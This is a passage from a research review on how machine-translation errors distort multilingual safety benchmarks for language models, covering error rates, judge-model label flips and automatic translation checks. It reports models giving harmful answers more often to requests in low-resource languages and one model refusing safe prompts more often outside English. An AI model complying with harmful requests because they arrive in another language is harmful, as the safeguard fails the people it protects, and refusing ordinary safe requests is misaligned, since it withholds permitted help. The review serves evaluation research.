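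People who rated a subset of the translations gave an average score of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.93 when OPUS-MT was the only system. French scored 0.96, and Spanish and Italian both scored 0.94. An average of 0.95 could mean that one translation in 20 failed or that many had slight flaws, so it doesn't necessarily imply a 5% error rate.

The most relevant check of translations into African languages has no published error rate. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of about 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages, including Igbo, Swahili, Twi and Wolof. Native speakers labelled the English prompts as safe or unsafe, and Google Translate then translated them. Annotators reviewed the translations, looking specifically for changes in safe or unsafe intent, that is, label errors. They corrected the errors they found, but the paper's description of this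 step doesn't say how many there were.

### The measured rates side by side

The table converts pass rates and accuracy into error rates. Where two judges checked the same translations, it gives both results.

| Study | Translator | Text and sample | Judge | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nawal and colleagues | GPT-5.1 mini | 296 harmful requests per language | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | Changed action, target, constraints or detail | Chinese 0% and 2.0%, Hindi 0.3% and 1.0%, Swahili 3.7% and 7.1%, Igbo 6.1% and 13.5% |
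| Nawal and colleagues | GPT-5.1 mini or GPT-5.4 mini | The same 296 requests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meaning or harmful intent not fully kept | Haitian Creole 3.4%, Swahili 8.8%, Lao 11.5%, Igbo 26.0% |
| Nawal and colleagues | GPT-5.1 mini or GPT-5.4 mini | The same 296 requests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harmful intent not kept | Haitian Creole 0%, Swahili 2.0%, Lao 2.4%, Igbo 6.4% |
| Nawal and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 296 harmful web pages per language | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | Lost subject, action, target or technical detail | 0.3% to 2.7% in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili |
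| Hawkins and colleagues | NLLB | 100 model answers per language, into English | Native speakers | Different meaning | 1% to 9% in six languages, Irish and Tagalog 26% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 harmless training entries per language | Native speakers | Wrong meaning in at least one part | 1% to 2% in seven languages, Irish 17% |
| *When Safety Speaks a Language* | Google Translate | Sample of 100 harmful questions | Human proofreaders | Disagreement with the translation | About 3% on average across seven languages |
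| *IndicSafe* | Native speakers | 720 prompts in 12 languages, 40 to 100 in each | Bilingual reviewers | Prompt needed replacing | 3.9% overall, from 1.7% in Gujarati to 8.3% in Tamil |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Best of three systems | Subset of harmful prompts in four European languages | Human raters | No fixed threshold | Average score 0.95 out of 1 |

Each row differs from every other in translator, text, judge or definition, so a difference between rows can't be attributed to language. Comparing languages within a row is safer, but even there the Lao and Haitian Creole requests had a different translator from the Igbo and Swahili ones.

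### Does resource level predict the error rate?

Translation error rates are higher for languages with fewer resources when the differences in resources are very large. GPT-5.1 mini translated the requests into four languages, and the same two models judged all the translations. Chinese and Hindi, which have by far the most text of the four in the mC4 web collection, had error rates of at most 2%. The two judges found error rates of 3.7% and 7.1% for Swahili, which has much less text, and 6.1% and 13.5% for Igbo, which has the least.

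Among low-resource languages, the amount of text in mC4 is a less reliable predictor of the error rate. Haitian Creole has a fifth as much text as Swahili, but its error rate on Gemini's strict test was 3.4%, compared with 8.8% for Swahili. Igbo and Lao have almost the same amount of text, but Igbo's error rate was more than twice Lao's.

Both of these exceptions compare languages translated by different models. Among the languages GPT-5.1 mini translated, Swahili had fewer errors than Igbo, and among those GPT-5.4 mini translated, Haitian Creole had fewer than Lao. In each pair, the language with fewer errors was the one with more text, as resource level would predict. The exceptions may therefore be due to the newer translator.

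The differences in error rates may also be due to the languages themselves. Haitian Creole takes most of its vocabulary from French, so a model that knows French well could translate it better than the size of the Haitian Creole collection suggests. Auditing Swahili requests translated by GPT-5.4 mini would help separate the two explanations.

Hawkins and colleagues used one translator for all the answers, and resource level was still a weak predictor of accuracy. Danish, Greek and Tagalog are all at level 3, but the accuracy of their translated answers was 95%, 92% and 74%. Chinese and Spanish are at the top level, but their translated answers were less accurate than those in Hindi and Danish. The rank correlation between resource level and answer accuracy is about 0.3, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation is about 0.6 between resource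 level and the share of fully accurate training data, which Gemini 2.5 Flash translated. With only eight languages, neither value is precise.

Ning and colleagues' *LinguaSafe* data has a similar mismatch. Bengali and Malay are both in its lowest resource group, but their error rates were 71% and 36%.

A language's resource level describes how much text exists in it, but a translation system depends on the text it was trained on, especially text paired with its translation in another language. Two languages with equally large web collections may have very different amounts of paired text. They may also differ in how standardized their spelling is and how closely they resemble a language the system handles well.

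Human translators don't depend on web text in this way. In *IndicSafe*, reviewers replaced 4% of the prompts in both Hindi and Odia, although Hindi has far more text online. The samples were only 100 and 50 prompts, but the result is consistent with resource level affecting translations mainly when they are done by machine.

The languages with the least text have no published rates. Azime and colleagues list how much text each of their languages has in MADLAD, another web collection. Swahili has 2,400 megabytes and Igbo has 251, which is close to their ratio in mC4. Oromo has 88, Twi has 25 and Wolof has 5. The comparison table has no rates for these last three languages, so Igbo's 26% shouldn't be taken as an upper limit for low-resource languages.

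### How 71% and 6% can both be right

The error rate for the same translations can vary widely depending on the test. Of the 296 Igbo requests that Nawal and colleagues checked, GPT-4.1 rejected 6.1%, GPT-4o rejected 13.5% and Gemini rejected 26.0%. All three models accepted only 202 of the requests, so the error rate is 31.8% if a single rejection counts as an error. If only a loss of harmful intent counts, Gemini's rate falls to 6.4%.

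For instance, changing Leeds to Lyon in the earlier cinema question counts as an error if the test is whether the translation keeps the original meaning, but not if the test is only whether it keeps the harmful intent.

A reviewer who uses MQM may mark minor errors even if the meaning is intact. If one minor error is enough to count a translation as erroneous, 71% of translations can contain errors while nearly all of them keep their harmful intent.

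Counting partially accurate translations as errors changes both the error rates and the ranking of languages. In the training data that Hawkins and colleagues checked, Tagalog and Danish both had an error rate of 2% when only inaccurate translations counted. When partially accurate ones counted too, the rate was 41% for Tagalog, 19% for Danish and 43% for Irish.

Longer texts are also more likely to be marked wrong if a single error is enough to fail the whole translation. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of an error, independently of the others. A one-sentence prompt then has a 10% chance of failing, a five-sentence prompt 41% and a twelve-sentence prompt 72%, even though the translator is equally good in all three cases.

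Some translations are checked after they have been corrected, which also lowers the measured error rate. For example, the XSafety benchmark's pass rate is for the proofread dataset, not the original machine translation.

Which error rate matters depends on what the translations are for. If Nawal and colleagues' Igbo figures held for a set of 1,000 harmful prompts, about 260 translations would differ from the English in meaning or intent. A researcher comparing a model's answers to the same question in English and Igbo would need to correct all 260. About 64 would have lost their harmful intent, and a researcher who only needs the "harmful" labels to be right would need to relabel or retranslate those first.

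## How much do translation errors change the safety results that studies report?

Translation errors explain only a small part of the largest safety gaps between English and low-resource languages, though they could explain many of the small ones. The most direct evidence is for Igbo, where the gap narrowed from 27.5 percentage points to 23.3 when researchers discarded every request with a doubtful translation. It is less certain how much translation distorts the scoring of models' answers, because a judge model often labels an Igbo answer differently once it is translated into English, and no native speaker checked which label was right.

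### Keeping only the prompts that every judge accepted

On average, the ten models that Nawal and colleagues tested fetched the web page named in a harmful request 46.9% of the time in English and 67.4% in six other languages. The researchers treat fetching as a weakness because it brings the model one step closer to a harmful answer.

To check whether mistranslation had inflated this gap, they recalculated it using only the requests whose translations passed their audit, and compared each set with the same requests in English. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

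| Language | All 296 requests | Accepted by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | Accepted by Gemini | Accepted by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.0 | 7.2 | not checked | not checked |
| Hindi | 10.9 | 11.0 | not checked | not checked |
| Swahili | 18.9 | 19.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Igbo | 27.5 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Lao | 28.5 | not checked | 29.4 | not checked |
| Haitian Creole | 30.4 | not checked | 30.2 | not checked |

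On the 202 Igbo requests that all three judges accepted, the gap was 23.3 points (95% interval 20.2 to 26.3), about 85% of the original gap. In Swahili, 263 requests remained and the gap didn't change.

The 94 discarded Igbo requests must have had an average gap of about 36.5 points. Translations that lost the harmful intent would produce this result, but so could a change in the mix of requests. For example, 80 of the 296 requests ask for copyrighted text. The models fetched the page for 88.2% of these in English, so the rate had little room to rise in other languages. If the judges accepted most of the copyright requests, the filter would shrink the gap even with perfect translations. In Lao, the 34 discarded requests had a gap of about 22 points, smaller than the rest. The filter also leaves in any mistranslation that all the judges overlooked.

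The same filter had the opposite effect on how often models wrote harmful answers after fetching a page. Averaged over the ten models, the harmful share in Igbo was 7.1 points above English for all requests and 9.3 points above for the accepted ones. Faulty translations seem to have made the models look worse at deciding whether to fetch a page and better at avoiding harmful answers. Both effects would be expected if a request had lost its harmful part, because a model would then be less likely to decline it and less likely to write anything harmful. But the 2.2-point shift is small compared with the uncertainty. For the four commercial models, the increase on accepted Igbo requests was 31.0 points, with an interval from 25.4 to 36.4.

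### Changing the translator

Nawal and colleagues also tested the four commercial models on GPT-5.4 mini's alternative Hindi and Igbo translations. The fetching gap fell from 34.2 to 29.7 points in Igbo and from 4.3 to 1.0 points in Hindi.

The Hindi result is surprising because the audit had found almost nothing wrong with the original Hindi translations. If 1% of the prompts are faulty, correcting them can move the rate by at most one percentage point, but the Hindi rate moved by 3.3 points, or about 39 of 1,184 decisions. Chance may have played some part. If chance doesn't explain the change, translations that pass an audit must still differ in ways that affect a model's behaviour, such as formality or choice of words.

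The new Hindi translations also reduced the harmful share of answers, from 65.2% to 59.9%. Most of this fall came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Its harmful share dropped from 63.0% to 49.1%, although it had fetched a page for only 73 of the original Hindi requests. In Igbo the harmful share barely changed, from 75.8% to 76.1%.

Another experiment gives a rough estimate of how much translation alone matters. The researchers translated the non-English requests back into English and gave them to the same four models. The models read English in both cases, so any difference in results comes from changes made in translation. The table again shows how many points higher the fetching rate was than for the original English requests.

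| Language | Request in that language | Request translated back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Hindi | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Swahili | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| Igbo | 34.2 | 10.9 |

By this measure, translation could account for about a third of the Igbo gap and less than a quarter of the Swahili gap. These are probably overestimates, since the return translation also introduces changes. In Chinese and Hindi, however, the round trip produced a gap about as large as the one measured in those languages. A gap of 4 or 5 points is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves are less safe in Chinese or Hindi.

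### Labels that change when the answer is translated

Translating a model's answers before scoring them can also affect the results. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it does everything asked), and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. They then translated a sample of the answers into English with NLLB and had GPT-4o score them again with the same instructions. The counts for 163 Igbo answers were as follows.

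| | Harmful in English | Safe in English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in Igbo | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Safe in Igbo | 31 | 56 | 87 |
| Total | 93 | 70 | 163 |

The label changed for 45 answers, or 27.6%. The share labelled harmful rose by much less, from 46.6% to 57.1%, because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Comparing only the two shares would miss most of the label changes.

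The chance that a label changes depends on the original label. Of the 87 answers that GPT-4o had labelled safe, 31 were relabelled harmful, a flip rate of 35.6%. Of the 76 it had labelled harmful, 14 were relabelled safe, a flip rate of 18.4%. The other three languages had lower flip rates.

| Language | Answers | Labels changed | Safe to harmful | Harmful to safe | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
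| Igbo | 163 | 27.6% | 31 of 87 (35.6%) | 14 of 76 (18.4%) | 46.6% to 57.1% |
| Lao | 75 | 17.3% | 10 of 38 (26.3%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 49.3% to 58.7% |
| Swahili | 148 | 16.9% | 18 of 72 (25.0%) | 7 of 76 (9.2%) | 51.4% to 58.8% |
| Haitian Creole | 76 | 5.3% | 3 of 39 (7.7%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 48.7% to 51.3% |

The harmful share rose in all four languages, but the rise was statistically significant only in Igbo and Swahili.

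### From flip rates to a wrong safety score

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula that links a judge's errors to the rate a study reports. Let *t* be the true share of harmful answers, *a* the share of safe answers that the judge labels harmful, and *b* the share of harmful answers that it labels safe. Then, on average:

observed rate = *t* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *t*) × *a*

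The first term is the share of answers that are harmful and that the judge labels harmful, and the second is the share that are safe but that it wrongly labels harmful. As an illustration, if the labels from the Igbo text were all correct, *t* would be 0.466, *a* would be 0.356 and *b* would be 0.184. The formula would then give 0.380 + 0.190 = 0.570, which matches the observed 57.1% apart from rounding.

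Whether the judge overstates or understates harm depends on the true rate. With the Igbo flip rates, a true rate of 20% would appear as 45%, and a true rate of 80% would appear as 72%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the true rate *t* equals *a* / (*a* + *b*), which is about 66% here. The judge overstates harm below that rate and understates it above.

Translation errors also shrink the differences between models. The measured difference between two models' rates is the true difference multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 0.46 for Igbo, so a model that is 10 points safer than another would appear only 4.6 points safer.

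Flip rates that differ between languages can create an apparent gap in harm rates where none exists. If 20% of a model's answers were harmful in both Igbo and Haitian Creole, the flip rates in the table would give observed rates of 45% and 26%. This example probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers measured flip rates on a sample chosen so that about half the answers had a harmful label. Where harm is rare, many of the safe answers may be plain refusals, which are easier to label correctly.

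A researcher who knows the flip rates can reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Lee and colleagues estimate the flip rates from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. For a judge with flip rates of 30% and 10%, close to those for Swahili, and an observed rate of 30%, they calculate that about 200 human labels would narrow the 95% interval to 10 points. Less accurate judges require more labels because the variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of 1 − *a* − *b* (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). At the Igbo flip rates, this makes the variance nearly five times as large as with a perfect judge.

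### Why neither label is the truth

The correction can't be applied to the Igbo answers because they have no human labels. When a label changes, NLLB may have mistranslated the answer, or GPT-4o may have misread the original Igbo.

A third label helps separate these explanations. Nawal and colleagues translated 73 of the Igbo answers with Microsoft's Azure service, and GPT-4o scored those translations as well. All three labels agreed for 44 answers. For the other 29, the published agreement rates imply that the label from the Igbo text differed from the other two 9 times, the NLLB label 9 times and the Azure label 11 times. If most of the errors came from one route, its label would differ from the other two far more often than either of the others would.

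For Swahili, by contrast, the labels disagreed on 18 answers, and on 10 of these only the label from the original text differed from the others. This suggests that GPT-4o's misreading of Swahili caused more errors than translation did, although two translation systems can make the same mistake.

Labels also depend on the judge model, even without translation. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored answers in their original language, it agreed with GPT-4o on 72.7% of answers in Lao, 80.1% in Igbo, 84.9% in Haitian Creole and 86.4% in Swahili. In every language, it labelled fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o did. Translating answers into English raised the harmful share, while switching the judge from GPT-4o to Gemini lowered it. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell which change made the labels more accurate.

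Raters disagree even about English answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, a native speaker gave the same score as GPT-4o to 85% of English answers, 81% of Chinese answers and 78% of Hindi answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found strong disagreement between judge models about English answers.

Many of the changed labels are borderline. In the Igbo and Swahili samples, labels for the original and translated versions agreed 72.4% to 90.1% of the time when scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful, and 89.9% to 94.6% of the time when only scores of 4 or 5 did. Much of the disagreement was thus about whether an answer deserved a 2, for a restrained reply that doesn't endorse the request, or a 3, for one that engages with it and takes no precautions. Part of the increase may be automatic, because a stricter threshold leaves fewer harmful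 labels, and two sets of labels that are nearly all safe will agree most of the time.

A better translator may also help. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to translate 1,448 answers that the four commercial models had written in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili. The original and the translation received the same label for 95.3% of the answers overall, and for at least 94.7% in each language. When asked to answer in the language of the page they had read, these models gave harmful answers 7.1 points more often than when they answered the same requests in English. Scoring the translations instead reduced this difference only to 6.0 points. The better translator may not fully explain the high agreement, since the earlier samples included answers from much smaller models, whose Igbo was probably harder to translate.

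Where human labels exist to check against, translating the text first tends to make detection more accurate for low-resource languages. In *Translate, then Detect*, Llama 3.1 8B identified toxic posts more accurately from an English translation than from the original in six of seven low-resource languages. The posts were written and labelled by people, but none were in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. In a related test with ordinary toxicity classifiers, translation helped more in languages that the translation system translated well.

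*Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes how the model's developers translated answers in some languages into English before judging them but judged others untranslated, depending on which method performed better on a development set. This should make each score more accurate, but a comparison between two languages may combine two different kinds of error.

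### When misunderstanding looks like safety

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request rarely gives useful help with it. A judge that looks only for harmful content labels the confused answer safe. The safety score is the same whether the confusion comes from a garbled translation or from the model's own weakness in the language.

Nawal and colleagues tested comprehension by having each model write an English summary of each request. The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 48.4% of those in Haitian Creole, 44.0% in Swahili, 27.1% in Lao and 10.0% in Igbo.

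Bad translation explains little of this. The small models understood only 10.8% of the Igbo requests that both GPT judges had accepted, and only 14.2% of those that also passed a back-translation check. The commercial models understood 73.5% of the full Igbo set, so most of the requests were intelligible.

The researchers also had a model classify a sample of the non-harmful answers to estimate how often models refused and how often they simply failed. The table covers requests where a model fetched the page and gave an answer the judge could score. "Low-resource" is the average for Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

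| Models | Request language | Harmful | Refused | Unusable answer | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small models | English | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| Four small models | Low-resource | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% | 1.1% |
| Four commercial models | English | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Four commercial models | Low-resource | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

The small models gave more unusable answers in the low-resource languages than in English, which lowered their rate of harmful answers by almost 12 points and made them seem safer. They refused slightly less often than in English. The commercial models understood far more of the requests and gave more harmful answers.

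Splitting the requests by whether the small models understood them supports this reading. With copyright requests excluded, the share of harmful answers rose from 67.9% in English to 71.0% in the low-resource languages when the models had understood the request, and fell from 63.8% to 53.7% when they had not. The comprehension test and the answers came from separate runs, so the link between comprehension and harmful answers is a correlation.

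The figures for refusals and unusable answers are also uncertain, because no human checked the classifier's labels. Some vague answers that the classifier labeled unusable may have been indirect refusals.

The same problem appears in *MSTS* (2025), a safety test that combines text with images. One model, MiniCPM 2.6, was "safe by accident" in 47.8% of its answers to translated prompts, compared with 5.0% for English prompts. *MSTS* suggests that a more capable version of the model might be less safe.

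Azime and colleagues avoid this mistake by grading safety and language quality separately. Under their scoring guide, an answer that avoids harm only because it is incoherent, irrelevant or incomplete doesn't count as safe. Determining whether the model or the translated prompt caused such an answer still requires checking the prompt.

### Which gaps could translation errors explain?

A useful first test is to compare the gap in refusal rates between languages with the share of faulty prompts. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts in English and 69.5% in Turkish, a gap of 28 percentage points. They also had a judge model label every prompt in their safety datasets without seeing its other versions. Of the prompts it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 7.1% benign in Turkish.

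Even if every one of those translations had really become harmless, they would explain only about a quarter of the Turkish gap. The true share for XSTest could be higher, because its prompts are borderline by design and the judge's labels matched less often than average. It could also be lower, because the judge's labels differed from the datasets' own on 11.3% of the English prompts, which had not been translated.

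Tested on the same translations as Llama, Qwen 2.5 7B showed a much smaller fall in refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts, from 81.5% in English to 75.1% in Turkish. Its main problem was with safe prompts, where its refusal rate rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11 languages. Translations that softened the prompts could not explain that rise, and they should have reduced Qwen's refusals of unsafe prompts too. The difference between the two therefore comes mostly from the models themselves.

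Small gaps between languages are harder to interpret. In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison of five European languages, Llama 3.1 8B's overall safety score ranged from 97.2% in English to 99.4% in French. If translation had made 3% of the French prompts harmless, that alone could produce the difference. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards in other languages tend to be slightly weaker than in English. Its human annotators could overrule the judge model when it made errors, but in any such exercise that uses translated prompts, a few faulty translations could still account for a slight difference.

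Even a large gap between languages in a single category can be misleading, because many of the prompts may share a phrase and therefore the same translation error. Friedrich and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 gave safe answers to 55.1% of the propaganda prompts in English and 96.5% in German. They reviewed examples by hand and concluded that translation was not the cause. However, in one example they print, the English prompt is for a "fake news article" about Donald Trump, while the German has "gefälschten Artikel", a fake or forged article, with no word for news. The model answered the English prompt with a joke about burgers and refused the German one. A request for a forgery may sound more deceptive, and if the same wording recurs throughout the category, it could affect many of the results.

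Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the other models responded differently to the German prompts. Of the ten models the researchers studied in depth, five were safer on propaganda in German than in English, and five were less safe.

Claims about a single language are similarly vulnerable because one translator's habits can affect every prompt in that language. A study of the commercial models in Hindi alone would have reached a different conclusion with each of the two translators.

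## Can automatic checks tell when a translation has changed the harm?

Automatic checks usually catch translations that have failed outright, such as refusals and strings of repeated words. They are much less reliable at detecting whether a fluent translation is still as harmful as its source. One judge model rejected 29 of 30 accurate Amharic translations, and another rejected English prompts that nobody had altered. Translating the text back into English avoids the need for a judge model that works in Amharic, but the second translation adds errors and can hide those in the first.

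Dataset builders can choose between five main checks.

| Check | What it compares | Faults it can catch | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Source and translation | Softening, omissions, a changed target | Any fault in a language the judge reads badly |
| Error list | Source and translation, phrase by phrase | Wrong words, with their position | Omissions, and lost harm that looks like a small language error |
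| Embedding similarity | Two vectors, one for each text | Refusals, text on another subject | A lost "not", one changed noun |
| Back-translation, then meaning | The English source and the English that comes back | Large changes in meaning | Faults that the return trip repairs |
| Back-translation, then label | The safety labels of those two English texts | Harmful text that has become harmless, or the reverse | Changes that leave the label the same |

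### Asking a judge model whether the intent survived

The simplest approach is to show a judge model the source and the translation and ask whether the request is still the same. Because the judge processes the whole text, it could detect that a question about ruining a neighbour's lawn has become one about settling a dispute. But it must process the target language well and not refuse to assess harmful material.

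*HaloGuard 1.0* used this check on harmful prompts and discarded a translation only if the judge explicitly rejected it. It didn't check benign prompts because a softened benign request is still benign. But translation can also make a benign prompt harmful, for example when a translator takes "kill it in the market" literally.

In an Amharic pilot, the judge rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts that a manual review and the refusal filter had found accurate. The sample is small, but the true rate of false rejections is almost certainly above 80%. The developers concluded that even leading models could not reliably assess such translations, and switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Prompts in these languages now go through only the filters for refusals and repetition, which can't detect a softened request. The pilot contained only accurate translations, so it doesn't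 show how many softened ones the judge would have caught.

Judges also make mistakes in languages they handle well. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, studied prompts that mix languages. They split each harmful request into the requested action ("Write a script") and the harmful content ("exploit vulnerabilities"), then put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish. This produced nine versions of each of 245 requests, including the unchanged English. Claude Haiku 5.5 then judged whether each version kept the original intent. The table shows how many versions it rejected.

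| Requests | Unchanged English | Eight translated versions |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 24 of 28 (86%) | 183 of 224 (82%) |
| All others | 0 of 217 (0%) | 12 of 1,736 (0.7%) |
| Total | 24 of 245 (9.8%) | 195 of 1,960 (9.9%) |

The judge rejected about one version in ten overall, but it rejected almost the same share of prompts that no one had translated, so the total does not measure damage from translation. All 24 of the untranslated prompts it rejected asked for copyrighted material. Perhaps the judge did not classify such requests as harmful, which would leave no harmful intent to preserve. It rejected very little on other topics, so its mistakes depended far more on the subject than on the language.

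The judge also returned an empty reply for 117 of the 2,205 versions. At least 105 of these concerned chemical or biological topics, possibly because the judge's safeguards blocked an answer. Zhou and colleagues kept a request only if all nine versions passed. This rule removed all 45 copyright requests in their sample and 17 of the 20 chemical or biological ones, which changed the range of harms the test covered. They point out that no human validated the judge's decisions.

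How a judge gives its verdict can also matter. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) introduces MSafeTemp, a collection of more than a million safety prompts. The researchers built it by replacing the harmful words in English prompts with placeholders, translating the templates, and filling the gaps with new words in the target language. In early versions, the judge model sometimes described a prompt as harmful in its reasoning but returned the opposite verdict, which caused most of the rejections. The researchers solved this by asking for a separate yes-or-no answer on each criterion and combining the answers in code. They also removed a grammar check, because most of the errors it flagged in a German audit were false alarms and it sometimes introduced new errors.

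In the final process, 99.5% of the templates in 44 languages counted as valid after up to three rounds of repairs. Either nearly all the translations were good or the judge missed faults, and we can't tell which from the pass rate alone. The judge also saw the templates without their harmful words at that stage, so it could check only the surrounding text.

Human raters later made 600 judgments of finished prompts in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. They often considered a softened or fictional version of a harmful request still harmful. This is a disagreement about harm rather than a translation fault, but it makes a judge's approval of a "benign" label weaker evidence than its approval of a "harmful" one.

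### Listing the errors one by one

A judge model can also list a translation's errors in the style of MQM, as in the loop that Ning and colleagues used to refine *LinguaSafe*. The list gives the exact phrase for each error, so a person who knows the language can confirm the error and decide whether it affects the harm.

*CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś et al., 2026) tested three open models with at most 30 billion parameters and one commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. Each model read a paragraph and its translation, then listed the errors with their severity, suggested corrections, scored the translation from 0 to 100 and wrote an improved version. The study compared the results with human assessments of translations from Czech into German and from English into Italian and Ukrainian.

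The models listed some errors more than once and invented others, so the researchers removed duplicates and any error whose quoted phrase didn't occur in the translation. For Ukrainian, this removed 36.7% of the errors listed by Qwen3, 33.0% of EuroLLM's, 15.9% of Gemma 3's and 4.7% of Gemini's. The filter can't detect errors that a model wrongly reports in phrases that do occur. Even after filtering, the number of errors listed for the same Ukrainian translations ranged from 7,996 for Gemma to 15,357 for Qwen. A dataset builder who rejects every translation with a listed error could therefore get very different results from these two models.

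The open models were better at comparing translation systems than at comparing individual translations. Qwen and Gemma scored 0.83 and 0.82 for agreement with human rankings of the systems, where 1 is perfect, while CometKiwi, the quality estimation tool that Al Sahili and colleagues used, scored 0.60. On single paragraphs, all three open models agreed with people significantly less than specialized scoring tools did. The single-paragraph result is more relevant to filtering a safety dataset, which means accepting or rejecting one prompt at a time.

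Omissions are hard to assess in this way because a translation that drops "without her knowing" contains no wrong phrase to mark. Guttmann and colleagues asked the models to quote the missing words from the source, but the standard scoring method counts only errors that have a position in the translation. Their accuracy figures for marked errors therefore don't show how well the models find omissions, even though a single omission can remove the harm from a request.

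### Measuring how similar the two texts are

Software can also convert the source and its translation into vectors and discard the translation if the vectors' similarity falls below a threshold. This takes little enough computation to run on millions of texts.

Similarity checks work best on large errors. The refusal filter in *HaloGuard 1.0* succeeds because "I can't help with that" is far in meaning from almost any prompt. A dropped "not" in the question about keeping a dog from biting the postman is harder to catch, because the subject and nearly all the words stay the same, so the two vectors are likely to be close.

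An experiment with English dialects illustrates how a low score can also be misleading. To test the safety filters of image generators, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts from standard American English into African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. They then used CLIP, a model that matches text with images, to measure how similar each dialect version was to its original.

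Average similarity ranged from 0.97 for harmful prompts in Indian English to 0.61 for harmless prompts in Chicano English, although a separate check found that nearly all the dialect versions kept their content. A threshold of 0.80 would therefore pass most of the first group and wrongly reject most of the second.

To test whether the safety filters react to dialect or to any unusual text, the researchers also added random typos to the original prompts until they were as far from the originals, as measured by CLIP, as the dialect versions were. The matched distances show that a translation check using CLIP can give a faithful version and a corrupted one the same score. A model designed to compare sentences across languages might do better than CLIP, but it would still reduce every kind of difference to one number.

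### Translating back and comparing the meaning

Back-translation lets a checker work entirely in English. Using different systems for the two trips reduces the risk that both make the same mistake.

A mismatch between the two English texts doesn't always mean that the translation is wrong. Swahili, for example, doesn't distinguish between "he" and "she", so a question about reading a partner's messages "without her knowing" may come back as "without him knowing". The Swahili is correct, but a strict comparison would count this as a change in the target of the request. A mismatch can also arise when the system that translates the text back into English makes a mistake.

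Back-translation can also hide errors. If a translator renders "weed" in "Where can I buy weed?" with a word for garden weeds, the system translating back into English may still produce "weed". The English sentence then matches the original, although the translated prompt is harmless. An English word left untranslated is just as easy to miss, because the system can copy it unchanged. A strong language model may also turn garbled text into fluent English by inferring the intended meaning.

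The result also depends on how the checker compares the two English texts. Zhou and colleagues measured how many characters matched and in what order. Whole sentences averaged 0.79 after a round trip through Chinese and 0.89 through Spanish, where 1 means identical text. They caution that this score does not measure meaning. On the same scale, the question about the dog and the postman scores 0.96 against a version without "not", which is higher than both averages even though removing "not" reverses the question.

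Kim and colleagues compared meaning more directly and on a much larger scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated their dialect prompts back into standard English, and three automatic scorers compared the results with the originals.

| Scorer | Question | Result for 23,067 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Is the text flagged as harmful? | Same answer for 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | How harmful would the image be, on five levels? | Same level for 94.9%, within one level for 99.97% |
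| A Llama model trained to compare content | Do the texts have the same content? | Same for 98.5%, different for 0.07% |

The Llama model compared every pair twice, with the order of the texts reversed the second time. Its answer changed for 1.5% of pairs.

These results are strong evidence that the dialect versions kept their general meaning, but the averages include about 12,000 harmless prompts, which almost always stayed at the lowest level. Claude gave the same level to 88.3–92.3% of the harmful prompts, depending on the dialect, so about one in ten changed level. The average level also fell slightly in all five dialects, from 2.64 to between 2.58 and 2.63. Some of these changes may only reflect inconsistency in Claude's ratings, but a 10% disagreement would be worth investigating in a dataset that grades severity.

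Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all three scorers are automatic and that the audit can't replace native speakers' judgments of whether the dialect is natural or stereotyped. They also argue that the audit underestimates the quality of the dialect versions, because the comparison includes errors from translating both into the dialect and back. This is true only if translating back adds more errors than it hides.

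The audit also left out some difficult prompts. The researchers kept a harmful prompt only if GPT-5.4 had translated it into all five dialects. They later excluded 13 dialect versions of the most extreme prompts because every model they tried refused to translate them back. English dialects are also much closer to standard English than Amharic or Igbo is, so the audit is best read as showing what back-translation can achieve in favourable conditions.

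### Translating back and comparing the safety labels

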